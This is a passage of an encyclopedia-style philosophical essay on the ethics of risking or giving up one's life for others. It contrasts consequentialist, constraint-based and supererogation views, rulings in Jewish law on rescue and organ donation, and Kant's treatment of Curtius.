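# Giving up or risking one's own life for others: consequentialist and constraint-based views

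## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of self-sacrifice concerns what a person may, must or must not give up for others. The hardest question is whether someone may die, or run a serious risk of dying, because the result would be better overall. Philosophers who judge acts by their outcomes usually think so, and often think the person must. Some religious writers and some followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant believe in a rule against it. Many philosophers think the sacrifice is allowed but not required.

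In a simple example, water is rising in a tunnel where five strangers are trapped. A passer-by can go in and close a gate that will keep the water away from them, but will certainly drown. Nobody else can reach the gate. The passer-by has no children, has made no promises and is not a firefighter on duty.

### Four answers

Anyone who ranks acts by the total good they produce will say that the passer-by must go into the tunnel, since five people live and one dies. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* is a person who has to die to save just two others. People who don't care only about outcomes can give the same answer. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held that where no such duty stands in the way, one must do the most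 good one can. So if going into the tunnel breaks no duty, Ross's passer-by has to go. Luther and Calvin reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) contrasts with the Catholic one, nobody can do more than God commands, so even martyrdom is strictly a duty.

The more familiar answer is that going in is allowed and admirable. The passer-by does something better by closing the gate, but would do nothing wrong by staying outside. Most people who reject outcome-only ethics want to say this. Long before modern philosophers had terms for the idea, the Catholic tradition distinguished commandments that bind everyone from counsels for those who seek perfection.

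One can also hold that the act is merely allowed. A libertarian who thinks people own their bodies, and owe others nothing beyond leaving them alone, will find no wrong in either choice. Such a libertarian may still admire the rescuer, but for reasons outside the theory of rights. "Merely allowed" fits best where the sacrifice does very little good. Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, imagines undergoing great pain to spare someone else a minor inconvenience, and calls this permissible but foolish. His theory ranks one act above another only if it does better on both the total good and the good of everyone except the person acting, and it treats an act as right when no alternative outranks it. Accepting great pain for a trivial benefit does worse on the total but better for everyone else, so neither choice outranks the other and both are right. But if each life counts the same,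 drowning to save five does better on both counts, so Sider's theory requires the passer-by to enter the tunnel.

Finally, the act may be forbidden. Augustine, the early Christian bishop, noticed that the commandment against killing, unlike the one against false witness, does not mention a neighbour, and concluded that it also forbids killing oneself. Other defenders of the sanctity of life, some of them atheists, argue that people must respect every human life, including their own. Before applying such a rule to the tunnel case, many who accept it would want to know whether the passer-by is aiming at death or only expects it.

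### Outcomes, constraints and options

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, counting everyone's good equally unless stated otherwise. Philosophers use the word for a family of theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* reports no agreement on exactly which ones belong. The division that matters most for self-sacrifice is between act and rule consequentialism. Act consequentialists judge each act by its outcome. On their view, the passer-by must close the gate because closing it leaves more people alive. Rule consequentialists choose rules "solely in terms of the goodness of their consequences" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule Consequentialism*, 2003) and then judge acts by those rules.

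That second step can reverse the verdict. In Brad Hooker's version, the right rules are those that would do the most good if a large majority of people, say 90 per cent, took them to heart. A rule such as "die whenever two others would live" would be very hard to instil, and many people would break it anyway, so the best set of rules may well let the passer-by stay outside. It is unclear how far this goes, because a severe rule that people obey 30 per cent of the time could conceivably do more good than a mild one that they obey 80 per cent of the time. Some rule utilitarians, by contrast, argue for a general ban on suicide, even suicide that benefits others, because a society that kept to the ban would do better than one without it. (Utilitarianism is the best-known kind of consequentialism, and measures outcomes by happiness or welfare.) So only the act version gives a definite consequentialist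 answer to a case of self-sacrifice. Act consequentialists find it odd that other people's likely errors should settle what the passer-by ought to do.

Real rescuers also do not know how things will turn out, so many consequentialists judge an act by its expected outcome, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the gate is sure to close and the passer-by has a one-in-ten chance of drowning. Counting lives, the expected outcome is five saved minus a tenth of a life lost, or 4.9. If instead the gate is rusted and has a one-in-ten chance of closing, while the passer-by is certain to drown, the expected gain is half a life and the loss is one life. A consequentialist who goes by expected outcomes must then forbid going in, however brave it would be.

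Others judge an act by its actual consequences. The encyclopedia's example is Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, after which the bus crashes and the teenager dies. On this view Alice acted wrongly, though nobody would blame her, whereas she acted well if we judge her by what she could reasonably expect. The two standards differ little in most of what follows, but the difference matters a good deal where the danger is uncertain.

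A constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act even when doing it would have the better outcome. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five people who each need a transplant by killing a healthy patient and sharing out the organs. Act consequentialists have trouble explaining why the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient. People who believe in a constraint against killing can explain this easily, and they add that the surgeon may not kill even to prevent several other killings, because the constraint forbids each person to kill rather than requiring them to minimize the number of killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the most familiar deontological theories as those that make some choices wrong whatever their effects. Some defenders of constraints hold that they can be overridden when the stakes pass a threshold.

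A self-regarding constraint limits what one may do to oneself, and a ban on endangering one's own life is the obvious example. The surgeon, by contrast, harms someone else, and the usual objection is that the victim did not consent. That objection does not apply to a volunteer, so a self-regarding constraint needs its own defence.

An option is a moral permission not to do what is best overall. An option to favour oneself permits a person to take nine units of some good rather than give ten to another, and it is this kind that permits the passer-by to stay outside. With an option to sacrifice oneself, a person may give nine units to another rather than keep ten. Samuel Scheffler, who made such permissions a central topic in the 1980s, suggested that people may give their own good more weight than others' good, perhaps up to ten times more. At ten times the weight, a person's own life would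 outweigh the lives of five strangers.

The option to sacrifice becomes important when a sacrifice saves no more than it loses, as when someone dies to save one stranger who has fewer years left to live. Act consequentialists have to say that this is wrong, though most people don't think it is.

A supererogatory act is better than another permissible act but not required. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* (Muñoz 2021) gives the example of enduring injury to save a life, but also lists doing a favour and granting forgiveness, so the acts need not be heroic. The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. Supererogation depends on an option, because unless the passer-by may stay outside, going in is required. But an option is not enough, since spending the evening at home may be a good use of one without being supererogatory.

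The options to sacrifice reflect a broader claim, the self-other asymmetry, which holds that morality treats harm to oneself differently from the same harm to someone else, other things equal. Sider illustrates it with two stories. In one, Gallant would enjoy a film but stays at home anyway, which is at worst silly. In the other, Goofus holds a ticket that only Gallant can use and tears it up out of spite. Gallant loses the same pleasure in both stories, but only Goofus does wrong.

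### Risking death, foreseeing it, and dying as a means

In the tunnel case, "giving one's life" can describe at least three kinds of act, depending on what the passer-by knows and aims at, though people often speak as if it were only one.

If the passer-by has a fair chance of getting out again, going in is a risk. Someone who knows the dangers of skydiving and dies doing it has helped cause their own death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* does not count this as suicide, because the skydiver did not intend to die. Everybody takes some risks with their life, if only by driving, so a ban on all such risks would be unworkable. The serious disputes are about how large a risk is acceptable, and for what purpose.

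If drowning is certain, the passer-by foresees death and accepts it, but the death is not a means of saving the five, because the closed gate is what saves them. If the passer-by were washed into an air pocket and walked out an hour later, the rescue would have succeeded just as well, and the outcome would be better.

The case is different when the death itself brings about the good result. The encyclopedia mentions a captured spy who chooses to die so that torture cannot bring out vital military secrets. The spy's death protects the secrets, and the plan fails if the spy survives in the captors' hands. Such a person brings about their own death as a means, though they may want to live as much as the passer-by does. Wanting to be dead is not the test of whether someone intends their own death, since hardly anyone who intends it wants it for its own sake.

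Many constraints depend on this difference. Under the doctrine of double effect, developed by Catholic theologians, a harm that one may not intend may sometimes be acceptable as a foreseen side effect. The distinction is harder to apply than the tunnel example suggests. Critics object that, with a little ingenuity, one can redescribe almost any result as merely foreseen. The philosopher Michael Cholbi raises a different challenge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Suicide* reports his argument, in a book on suicide, that a death can be intentional without being intended, so long as the person rationally endorses it in the circumstances. By that standard, a soldier who smothers a grenade to save his comrades may kill himself intentionally, even though he would much rather survive.

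The word "suicide" does not help sort these cases, because people apply it more readily to the deaths of villains than to those of virtuous people. It is clearer to ask what the person believed would happen and what had to happen for the plan to work.

### Whom the duty is owed to

Someone who thinks the passer-by must not go in needs to explain who would be wronged. The rule concerns the passer-by's own life, but that does not show that the passer-by would be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of a promise to a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The promise concerns only what the promiser wears, but it is owed to the friend. A duty to oneself is owed to oneself, and does not merely concern oneself. Some philosophers think such a duty is incoherent, because the person to whom a duty is owed can normally waive it.

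Older arguments against taking one's own life combine several of these. Aristotle thought that people who kill themselves do an injustice to the state but not to themselves. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave three grounds: the act goes against natural self-love, it injures the community, and it violates a duty to God, who gave life as a gift and alone may decide when it ends. One could accept any of these and reject the rest. There are also duties to particular people, above all to children and other dependents. And a person might hold that respect for human life is obligatory without being owed to anyone.

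The versions differ in scope. A duty to dependants may require a parent to stay on the bank while leaving a childless passer-by free to go in, so it can never support a ban that covers everyone. The claim that one owes society one's work or service looks weak when the rescuer's death saves five other members of society. A duty to God has the widest scope, if one accepts the theology, and the number of lives saved could not by itself cancel it. A duty to oneself would also bind hermits and orphans, but its defenders must explain why the rescuer's own consent does not remove it.

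### Too much and too little

Critics say consequentialism demands too much because it never lets a person decline to do the most good. Act consequentialism requires a person to die if that would save two strangers, and it forbids an evening of television whenever they could do more good at a food bank. There is no limit to how much a person must give, and no act counts as heroic, since the hero has only done what anyone must. A ban on self-sacrifice has the opposite problem, because it makes heroes wrongdoers. The English poet and churchman John Donne made this point around 1607 in *Biathanatos*, a defence of suicide that he did not mean to publish. He argued that if the law of nature commanded self-preservation without exception, every act of self-denial would break it, and the Church would have to explain why it permitted martyrdom.

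Some consequentialists accept the demand and say that we are at fault for not meeting it. In *Saints, Heroes and Utilitarians*, New (1974) examined two conflicts between utilitarianism and common beliefs about self-sacrifice. In the first, he thought the common belief was false, so utilitarians had nothing to change. In the second, he thought no change to utilitarianism could accommodate the belief, but he left open whether the belief was true. Other consequentialists separate wrongdoing from blame, so a passer-by who cannot bring himself to enter the water acts wrongly but may not deserve blame. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that staying out of the water is not wrong at all.

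It is also hard to argue people into the demand from cases they already accept. Peter Singer's example, in which one must ruin one's clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond, persuades nearly everyone. But a similar argument for the tunnel case would need a starting case in which it is just as obvious that someone is obliged to give up their own life.

Defenders of a ban usually answer Donne by narrowing it. They forbid intending one's own death but allow a martyr or a rescuer to accept death as a consequence of doing something else. The narrower ban permits what the passer-by at the gate does but still forbids what the spy does, though many people would call the spy a hero too.

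## Water for one of two travellers: Jewish law on putting your own life first

Jewish law took up self-sacrifice long before modern philosophers did, in a case like the flooded tunnel but with only one other life at stake. Two people are walking through a desert, and one of them has a jug of water. If they share it, both will die, but if one drinks it all, that one will reach a settlement. Ben Petura, an early rabbi, taught that both should drink and die so that neither has to see the other's death. According to Sefaria's *Pikuah Nefesh*, an online collection of translated Jewish texts, this was the accepted view until Rabbi Akiva taught that your own life takes precedence over your companion's.

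The passage is in the tractate Bava Metzia (62a) of the Babylonian Talmud, the more authoritative of the two main collections of rabbinic discussion. Blidstein calls it the classic text for discussions of self-sacrifice in Judaism. Jewish religious law, the halakhah, follows Akiva. But his ruling is a single short sentence, and rabbis still disagree about whether it permits or requires the holder of the jug to drink.

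### One verse, two rulings

Akiva bases his view on half a verse, Leviticus 25:36: "And your brother shall live with you." He takes "with you" to mean that your life comes first and your brother's comes alongside it. Ben Petura quotes no verse in the Talmud, but in the Sifra, an ancient rabbinic commentary on Leviticus, he quotes the same words as Akiva and concludes that the two travellers must share the water, as a translation from the Steinsaltz Center shows.

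Ben Petura's ruling has long puzzled readers, because both travellers die when one could have lived. Melech Westreich, a legal historian, collects several explanations (Westreich (2000), in *One Life for Another in the Holocaust*). One scholar suggests that the two were on a shared mission and depended on each other, so they owed each other more than strangers do. Others think that sharing left some chance of survival, or that the extra time half a jug would give was valuable in itself. The notes to *Aging and the aged in Jewish law* set out a harsher explanation from Moshe Feinstein, a leading American Orthodox authority of the twentieth century. In his view, the holder owes the companion aid, so keeping the water counts as taking away what keeps the other alive, which is close to murder. Nobody may save his own life by murder, so the holder must share.

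Neither rabbi gives the number of survivors as a reason for his ruling. An act consequentialist will reject Ben Petura's ruling, since one survivor is better than none. Akiva's ruling leaves someone alive, but so would giving all the water to the companion. If the two lives are equally valuable, a consequentialist has no reason to care which of them drinks. Otherwise, on this view, the water should go to whoever has more to live for or will do more good, and the holder has no special claim to it.

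Neither Akiva nor Ben Petura asks which traveller is the better or more useful person, but some ancient and medieval philosophers did compare people this way. Westreich cites the tenth-century philosopher al-Razi, who discussed almost the same case and thought the water should go to whoever would benefit mankind more. The Greek philosopher Hecaton imagined two wise men clinging to one plank after a shipwreck, and held that the one whose life was worth less, in itself or to the state, must let go. But he also thought that nobody could take the plank from a man who held it alone.

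Akiva and the consequentialist disagree more sharply if sharing the water might save both travellers. Naftali Berlin, a nineteenth-century rabbi, supposed that if they shared it they might last another day or two, and someone might find them. If each then had a 90 per cent chance of living, sharing would give an expected 1.8 survivors and drinking alone would give one, so a consequentialist would share. On Berlin's reading, Akiva still tells the holder not to share, because the holder need not accept even a possible danger to save another.

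One reading brings Akiva's position closer to a consequentialist view. The twentieth-century scholar known as the Chazon Ish concluded from the passage that one lasting life outweighs two brief reprieves (Sefaria's *Halacha Behar*). That explains why the travellers shouldn't share the water, but not why the survivor should be the one who happens to have the jug.

### May the holder give the jug away?

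Akiva's statement that your life "takes precedence" leaves open whether you may give up that precedence, the way someone first in a queue can let another person go ahead. It could express an option to favour yourself, which you are free not to use, or a self-regarding constraint against dying for your companion.

Washofsky, in *Aging and the aged in Jewish law*, states the ruling as a permission: the traveller with the water "may keep it all". A decent argument for this reading starts from a puzzle in a commentary called the Aruch LaNer, as reported by The Jewish Press (2024). The puzzle is why Akiva needed a different verse from Leviticus 18:5, which says that a person shall "live by" the commandments and which the rabbis commonly cited to show that one need not die to keep a commandment. Feinstein's account of Ben Petura suggests an answer. "Live by them" has three exceptions, idolatry,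 murder and forbidden sexual relations, so it could not help someone whose keeping of the water already looked like murder. Akiva needed another verse to clear the holder of that charge. If this is why he cited it, he only had to establish that the holder may drink.

Many authorities nonetheless take Akiva to forbid giving the water away. In his survey *Organ Transplants from Living Donors*, Halperin (2011), a physician and researcher in Jerusalem, treats it as clear that a man may not sacrifice his own life to save another, outside the special rules of war. He connects this with the ban on suicide, which he says holds even when the purpose is to save someone, and concludes that nobody may give up a vital organ, even willingly.

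This ban is wider than the one many Christian writers defend against Donne. The traveller who hands over the jug, like the passer-by at the gate, foresees death without aiming at it, so the doctrine of double effect would allow the gift, at least if the good is large enough to justify the loss. Halperin forbids the gift because death is certain, whether the traveller intends it or only foresees it. The rest of the Jewish argument is therefore mostly about degrees of danger.

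Sefaria's *With God in Hell, 3 Matters of Life and Death* describes a student in Auschwitz who asked Rabbi Z. H. Meisels for permission to die in place of a boy the guards had selected for killing. The guards would release a boy if somebody else took his place, because they cared only about the number. The boy was an outstanding scholar who might become a leader of great value to Judaism, and the student thought himself mediocre. He said that nothing he might yet achieve could be worth more than saving the boy. Meisels refused permission, on the principle that your own life comes first.

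The student made the same argument as al-Razi, but applied it against himself. It also had some support in Jewish law. In the seventeenth century, Rabbi Eliahu of Lublin forbade people to risk their lives for someone of equal merit, but he allowed and even praised the risk when a non-scholar took it to save a scholar. Later rabbis rejected this, including the founder of the Gur Hasidic sect, who ruled that a scholar's life has no priority over anyone else's.

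Meisels clearly read Akiva as forbidding the exchange. But one ruling given in a death camp, without books or colleagues, is weak evidence about the law in general. When a father in the same camp asked whether he could buy his son's release, knowing that the guards would take another boy instead, Meisels refused to rule, citing those conditions. Westreich found almost no record of rabbis in occupied Poland weighing one life against another.

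It is hard to tell how many rabbis take each side, because sources disagree about what some of them ruled. Westreich reports that Yechiel Weinberg, a rabbi who survived the Holocaust, allowed a person to sacrifice his life for another, and that Berlin thought it pious to accept danger for someone else. *Live Liver Transplantation*, a responsum (a written answer to a question of Jewish law) by a committee of the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), a Reform body, lists both men among those who forbid accepting even a possible danger for someone else. The committee's list is easier to check because it cites the two rabbis' own writings, while Westreich cites only an encyclopaedia for Berlin and nothing for Weinberg.

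### Entering danger to save someone

Unlike a traveller who gives away the only water, most rescuers expect to survive, and the Talmud requires them to help. It bases this duty on Leviticus 19:16, "You shall not stand idly by the blood of another," and gives the examples of someone who is drowning, being dragged away by a wild animal, or under attack by bandits. Each of these rescues is risky, but the Babylonian Talmud never specifies how much danger the rescuer must accept.

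In a story in the Palestinian Talmud, the less authoritative collection, Rav Imi is held captive in a dangerous place. One colleague gives him up for dead and says to wrap him in his shrouds. Another, Resh Lakish, declares that he will kill or be killed, and goes to free him by force (Sefaria's *End-of-Life in Halakha #4*). The rescue succeeds. In the late thirteenth century Meir HaCohen, a German rabbi, wrote that the Palestinian Talmud obliges people even to enter possible danger to save a life. He gave no reference, and later scholars mostly settled on this story as his source. It is thin support for a duty, because Resh Lakish chooses to go and nobody tells his colleague that he must go too. Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem, described the rescue as an act of piety.

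Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century author of the standard code of Jewish law, gave a better argument. He wrote that the victim's death is certain and the rescuer's is only possible. This is the closest the tradition comes to calculating expected outcomes. If the rescue has probability q of succeeding and probability p of killing the rescuer, the expected gain is q minus p lives. A sure rescue with a one-in-five risk has an expected gain of 0.8 lives. But Karo's rule leaves out q, and a hopeless attempt would do more harm than good even if the risk were small.

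Westreich objects that Karo reasons like an outsider with one rope and two people in trouble, who ought to throw it to the one who will otherwise surely drown. But the rescuer's own life is at stake, and Westreich asks whether the rescuer may give it some extra weight. This is Scheffler's idea of an option to favour oneself, which Westreich reaches from within the halakhah.

Karo discussed the duty in two commentaries but left it out of his code, the Shulchan Arukh. Joshua Falk, writing in Poland around 1600, explained that the great earlier codifiers, including Maimonides, had left it out as well. Other rabbis looked for a disagreement between the two Talmuds. The Aruch LaNer points out that the rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud ask why the Torah needs the verse about standing idly by, when another verse, about restoring what someone has lost, already implies a duty to rescue. They would not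 have needed to ask this if they had thought the first verse required risk, so the Aruch LaNer infers that they did not. The Babylonian Talmud takes precedence where the two conflict, so Halperin regards the point as settled.

Neither Westreich nor the Reform committee thinks the codes' silence shows that the rule was rejected. Westreich thinks Karo left it out for editorial reasons and still believed in it, and the committee calls the opposite inference an argument from silence. Still, most later authorities hold that there is no duty to accept even a possible danger to one's life, and many add that one may not accept it.

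The desert case can't settle whether people must risk their lives for others. Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German rabbi, argued that Akiva excuses the holder of the water only because sharing means certain death, so the holder would have to accept a lesser danger. Eliahu of Lublin, his contemporary, took Akiva to excuse people from uncertain danger as well. His reading needs something like Berlin's hopeful version of the story, in which the travellers may survive if they share. Isser Yehudah Unterman, a chief rabbi of Israel, pointed out that the Talmud says plainly that both will die. If he is right, neither Bacharach's nor Eliahu's conclusion about risk follows from the case.

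### The ruler who demands a limb

The most influential ruling on sacrificing a limb to save another person's life comes from David ibn Zimra (1479–1573), known as Radbaz, who led the Jewish community in Egypt. He was asked about a ruler who threatens to kill one Jew unless another lets him cut off a limb. The questioner had read that the second man must agree. HODS, an organisation concerned with organ donation in Jewish law, lays out the argument for this view. One may not break the Sabbath to save a limb, but one must break it to save a life. The Sabbath therefore outranks a limb, and a life outranks the Sabbath, so a life must outrank a limb.

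Radbaz held that a man must spend his money to rescue a friend but need not give up a limb. He cited the verse in Proverbs that calls the ways of wisdom "ways of pleasantness", and argued that the laws of the Torah must agree with reason. He could not imagine them requiring a man to let someone blind him or cut off his hand. He considered giving up a limb an act of piety and admired anyone who could do it. But he called a volunteer a "pious fool" if the cutting might kill him, because the volunteer's own possible death weighs more than his friend's certain one.

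Radbaz treats giving up a limb to save another person's life as supererogatory, whereas act consequentialists would require it, since a life is worth more than a hand. In 1800 Salomo Jessurun answered the same question about a sultan and a limb differently. In a responsum catalogued as *PEH872*, he ruled that saving a life comes before avoiding mutilation and that one must even endanger oneself to do so.

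His remark about the pious fool contradicts Karo almost word for word. Karo thought that the victim's certain death outweighs the rescuer's doubtful one, and Radbaz thought the reverse. Radbaz also seems to contradict himself. In a second responsum he says that a person who sees someone drowning or under attack must help even at a small risk. If the rescuer's death is nearly certain, or the chances are even, there is no duty to help, because perhaps the rescuer's blood is redder. But if the odds favour rescue, a bystander who does nothing has broken the commandment.

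Westreich takes this to mean that a rescuer must act whenever the chance of surviving is above one half. He observes that this would be a heavy duty, since he estimates that a soldier under artillery fire runs a risk of less than 20 per cent. A consequentialist would go further, because a rescue that is sure to work has an expected gain of a tenth of a life even if the rescuer has a 90 per cent risk of dying.

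Several writers have tried to reconcile the two rulings. Westreich thinks the limb case is different because nobody has a duty to give up a limb, so nothing justifies the added danger. Moshe Hershler, a rabbi who wrote on medicine and Jewish law, reads Radbaz as forbidding the risk when the rescuer's danger is as great as the victim's and requiring the rescue when the victim's danger is much greater. Hershler's reading explains the drowning examples better, but it is hard to fit with the phrase about one's own possible death outweighing a friend's certain one.

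Most later rabbis knew Radbaz for his harsher ruling, the one about pious fools, for reasons unrelated to its merits. It appeared in Venice in 1749, and a popular digest summarised it in the early nineteenth century. His ruling that imposes a duty appeared only in 1815, in Livorno, and the digest does not mention it.

They disagreed about what he meant, and the answer matters a good deal for organ donors. Waldenberg quoted the phrase to show that endangering oneself is forbidden. J. David Bleich, an American Orthodox scholar, considers such a rescue foolhardy but still a matter of choice, in a passage on hebrewbible.app's *Halakhah sur Les Proverbes 3:17*. Bleich also notices a detail that counts against Waldenberg's reading. Radbaz mentions that people have bled to death from a pierced earlobe, yet praises the man who gives up a hand or a foot. Surgery was crude in his time, so he evidently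 did not think that every risk of death makes a volunteer a fool.

### Risks that people take anyway

If any possible danger cancelled the duty of rescue, the duty would hardly exist. Unterman gives the example of a strong swimmer who lets someone drown for fear of catching cold. Yechiel Epstein, who wrote a widely used code in Lithuania at the end of the nineteenth century, accepted the majority view but warned people to weigh each case and not to protect themselves more than necessary.

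A more definite test compares the risk with those people run for ordinary purposes. Halperin reports that the kind of risk people take in everyday activity, or to earn a living, does not excuse anyone from saving a life. The test has a basis in the Talmud, where the rabbis remark that workers do dangerous jobs for their wages. *Organ Transplants*, a collection of responsa, connects the test with Radbaz's limit, on the grounds that people don't normally accept a fifty-fifty chance of death and so don't have to accept one for a rescue. Sefastia's *Gray Matter IV, Medical Issues, Live Organ Donations* includes a stricter version, in which the Torah requires taking a risk only if it is so small that people don't think of it as a risk.

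There is a wide gap between the two versions. A roofer or a deep-sea fisherman accepts dangers that would alarm an office worker, and it is unclear whose job sets the standard. Some rabbis have looked for a number instead. Around 1800, Akiva Eger wrote that a remote chance of one in a thousand does not count as danger, though he was discussing illness and the Sabbath. Another authority, the Sdei Chemed, seems to use one in ten thousand.

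None of these tests compares the rescuer's risk with the good at stake. Accepting a one-in-fifty risk of death to save someone who will otherwise certainly die has an expected gain of 0.98 of a life. But hardly anybody takes a risk that high in everyday activities such as commuting, so under the everyday standard the rescue is at most optional.

### Blood, bone marrow and kidneys

Blood donation is the easiest case, since the body replaces the blood within weeks and the risk is tiny. Halperin concludes that a donor must give blood to save a life. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Ask the Rabbi*, Bleich and the Israeli authority Shmuel Wozner agree when a patient needs a transfusion at once. Waldenberg disagreed, ruling that nobody could compel a blood donation because of the danger.

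Bone marrow also grows back, but donors traditionally go under general anaesthetic and may spend a couple of days in hospital. Rabbis disagree about whether these burdens are enough to cancel the duty. Moshe Shternbuch considers donation highly praiseworthy but optional, and Shlomo Zalman Auerbach thought people should coax a suitable donor into it. Bleich and Mordechai Willig say the donor is obliged, since people take similar risks for much less pressing reasons.

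In late 1990 doctors found that Meir Shor, a teenager in Queens, New York, had leukaemia and that only a marrow transplant was likely to save him. After six months and about three thousand tests, the searchers found a perfect match, but the potential donor refused, saying that he couldn't take time off work (Bleich, in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*). If marrow donation is only praiseworthy, he did nothing wrong, but on Bleich's view he did. Whether anyone may force such a person to donate is a separate question, and Halperin says that a patient may not save himself by compelling someone to donate an organ.

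Rulings on kidney donation changed as the surgery improved. Linzer, in *Living Organ Donation in Halakha*, notes that the early discussion tended to be about whether a person was permitted to donate at all. Waldenberg and Yitzchak Weiss, another leading authority, both said no. Weiss judged that both the operation and living with one kidney were dangerous. He would consider a dangerous rescue only if it was certain to save the other person, and early transplants often failed. Waldenberg added that the body is a loan from God, but he allowed that his ruling might change if the operation became much safer for the donor and much more useful to the patient, and if the donor gave the kidney wholeheartedly.

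Ovadia Yosef, who later became a chief rabbi of Israel, at first forbade living kidney donation, then ruled that it was permissible and a mitzvah, here meaning a good deed rather than a duty. Feinstein also permitted it. According to Yeshiva.co, the consensus now is to encourage donors, though nobody can be sure whether Radbaz would have called them pious fools.

A few rabbis now go further. Chaim Yosef Dovid Weiss, a judge of the Satmar Hasidic community in Antwerp, ruled that donating a kidney involves no danger and is a full obligation, which falls on relatives first. Eliezer Sternbuch of New York reached the same conclusion. They don't dispute what Radbaz said about limbs, but think a modern transplant is no longer the same sort of case. The American rabbi Yair Hoffman disagrees because the operation still kills about one donor in 5,000 at best, which is above the Sdei Chemed's one in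 10,000, and because some donors have lasting complications. He concedes that better surgery could change the answer.

His concession is fair, but safety may not be the only obstacle. Halperin says that even if the operation does not shorten the donor's life, the pain of surgery and recovery is enough to make donation voluntary. Radbaz, too, excused people from losing a hand without supposing that it would kill them. So a perfectly safe operation would remove only one of the two reasons against the obligation. Weiss of Antwerp would have to show that losing a kidney is more like losing blood than losing a limb. He has a case, since a donor ends up with no visible disability.

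Donating part of the liver is a harder case, since the donor's risk is higher. The Reform committee considered estimates that around 0.2 per cent of donors die, and a study in which 65 of 449 donors had complications. It decided that people may donate and deserve admiration if they do, but deserve no criticism if they refuse.

### Why one's own life comes first

The rabbis' reasons for the rule do not all support the same prohibitions. One reason is that a person's life is not their own property. Waldenberg's description of life as a loan is a version of this, and it explains why the traveller's consent makes no difference, since nobody can waive a claim that belongs to God. Saul Israeli, an Israeli rabbi, however, held that people do own their bodies. Even if life is on loan, that rules out killing oneself for private reasons but not necessarily risking one's life in a rescue, because a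 borrower may use a thing as the lender wishes, and God has commanded people to rescue one another. A ban on risky rescue also requires the assumption that God values the rescuer's safety more than the attempt.

The verse people quote most often for putting your own life first is "live by them." If the commandments are for living, nobody should die to keep the Sabbath. Read strictly, the verse would also forbid risking your life for any other commandment, including the command to rescue, so you could not jump into a river after a child. Feinstein did not extend it this far, because someone who dies to avoid breaking the Sabbath loses a life and saves none, whereas a rescuer risks a life to save one. He allowed people to accept a possible danger for a rescue but did not require it. Halperin similarly argues about killing that the reason for setting a commandment aside disappears when a life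 will be lost either way. By the same logic, the verse does not settle the desert case, where someone will die whoever drinks.

The third ground comes from a story about the Babylonian rabbi Rava. A man told Rava that the master of his village had ordered him to kill someone or be killed. Rava answered that he must let himself be killed, and asked what made him think his "blood is redder" than the other man's (Sefaria). Rava was forbidding murder, but Radbaz and others applied his question to self-sacrifice, arguing that a person who dies to save one other person acts as if the other's blood were redder. On this reasoning nobody may rank lives, so people should leave things as they are. The man with the jug keeps it, and the student at Auschwitz stays where he is.

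This is the only one of the three arguments that rests on the equal value of lives, which consequentialists also believe in. They conclude that when the numbers are the same, it doesn't matter who lives, so a volunteer is as free to die as to survive, whereas the rabbis conclude that equality forbids the exchange. The rabbis' inference seems strange when the life given up is the volunteer's own, because a volunteer need not think the other person's life is worth more. People let others go first every day without believing themselves inferior. The argument works better against the Auschwitz student, who did claim that the other boy's life was worth more than his own.

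Equality of blood is also no argument against donating a kidney. Bleich notes that the principle calls for doing nothing only when the rescuer's danger is at least as great as the victim's. A donor who accepts a risk of death of one in several thousand to save someone from near-certain death does not rank anyone's life above anyone else's. It is also unclear what the principle implies when the sacrifice would save more than one life, as in the case of the passer-by at the gate. Rabbis have disagreed sharply about this, and some, such as Abraham Isaac Kook, thought that a threat to the whole Jewish people could make self-sacrifice a duty.

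## Curtius and the chasm: Kant on dying for one's country

The rabbis mostly compared one life with one other, but Immanuel Kant used as a test case a Roman legend in which a young man, Marcus Curtius, dies for a whole city. In *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), the historian Livy writes that an earthquake, or something like it, opened an enormous pit in the middle of the Forum that nobody could fill. The seers said that for their republic to last for ever, the Romans must sacrifice there whatever the strength of Rome lay in. While others wondered what this could be, Curtius asked indignantly whether Rome had anything more precious than the arms and courage of its men. He devoted himself to the gods below and leapt into the pit on horseback, in full armour, and the crowd threw offerings in after him. According to an ancient summary of the history, *Livy, Periochae 6-10*, this happened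 in 362 BC and the chasm closed.

Curtius is more like the captured spy than the passer-by in the tunnel, because he does nothing useful in the pit and Rome benefits only because it loses him. For a consequentialist who goes by expected outcomes, the main question is how far to trust the seers. Livy's seers promise only that the republic will last, but suppose that 30,000 people would otherwise die. Then the leap has a positive expected outcome if the chance that the seers are right is greater than one in 30,000.

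Kant raised the case of Curtius in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in a list of casuistical questions, hard cases attached to his account of a duty. In the translation in the University of Utah's *Immanuel Kant*, a selection of his writings on suicide, he asks whether it is "self-murder to plunge oneself into certain death" to save one's country, as Curtius did. He then asks whether a martyr who deliberately dies for the good of mankind is also a hero, "like the former case", which suggests he already considered Curtius one. The Cambridge translation, quoted in Ramsauer's *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (2026), does not include those words. Kant does not answer either question in the list.

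### Three arguments and how far they go

Kant thought that people owe it to themselves to stay alive. He accepted that someone who ends their own life may also wrong a spouse, a child, fellow citizens or God, but he set these wrongs aside and asked whether people must preserve their lives simply because they are persons. He answered the charge that a duty to oneself is a contradiction by thinking of the same human being in two ways, as a natural creature and as a free moral agent.

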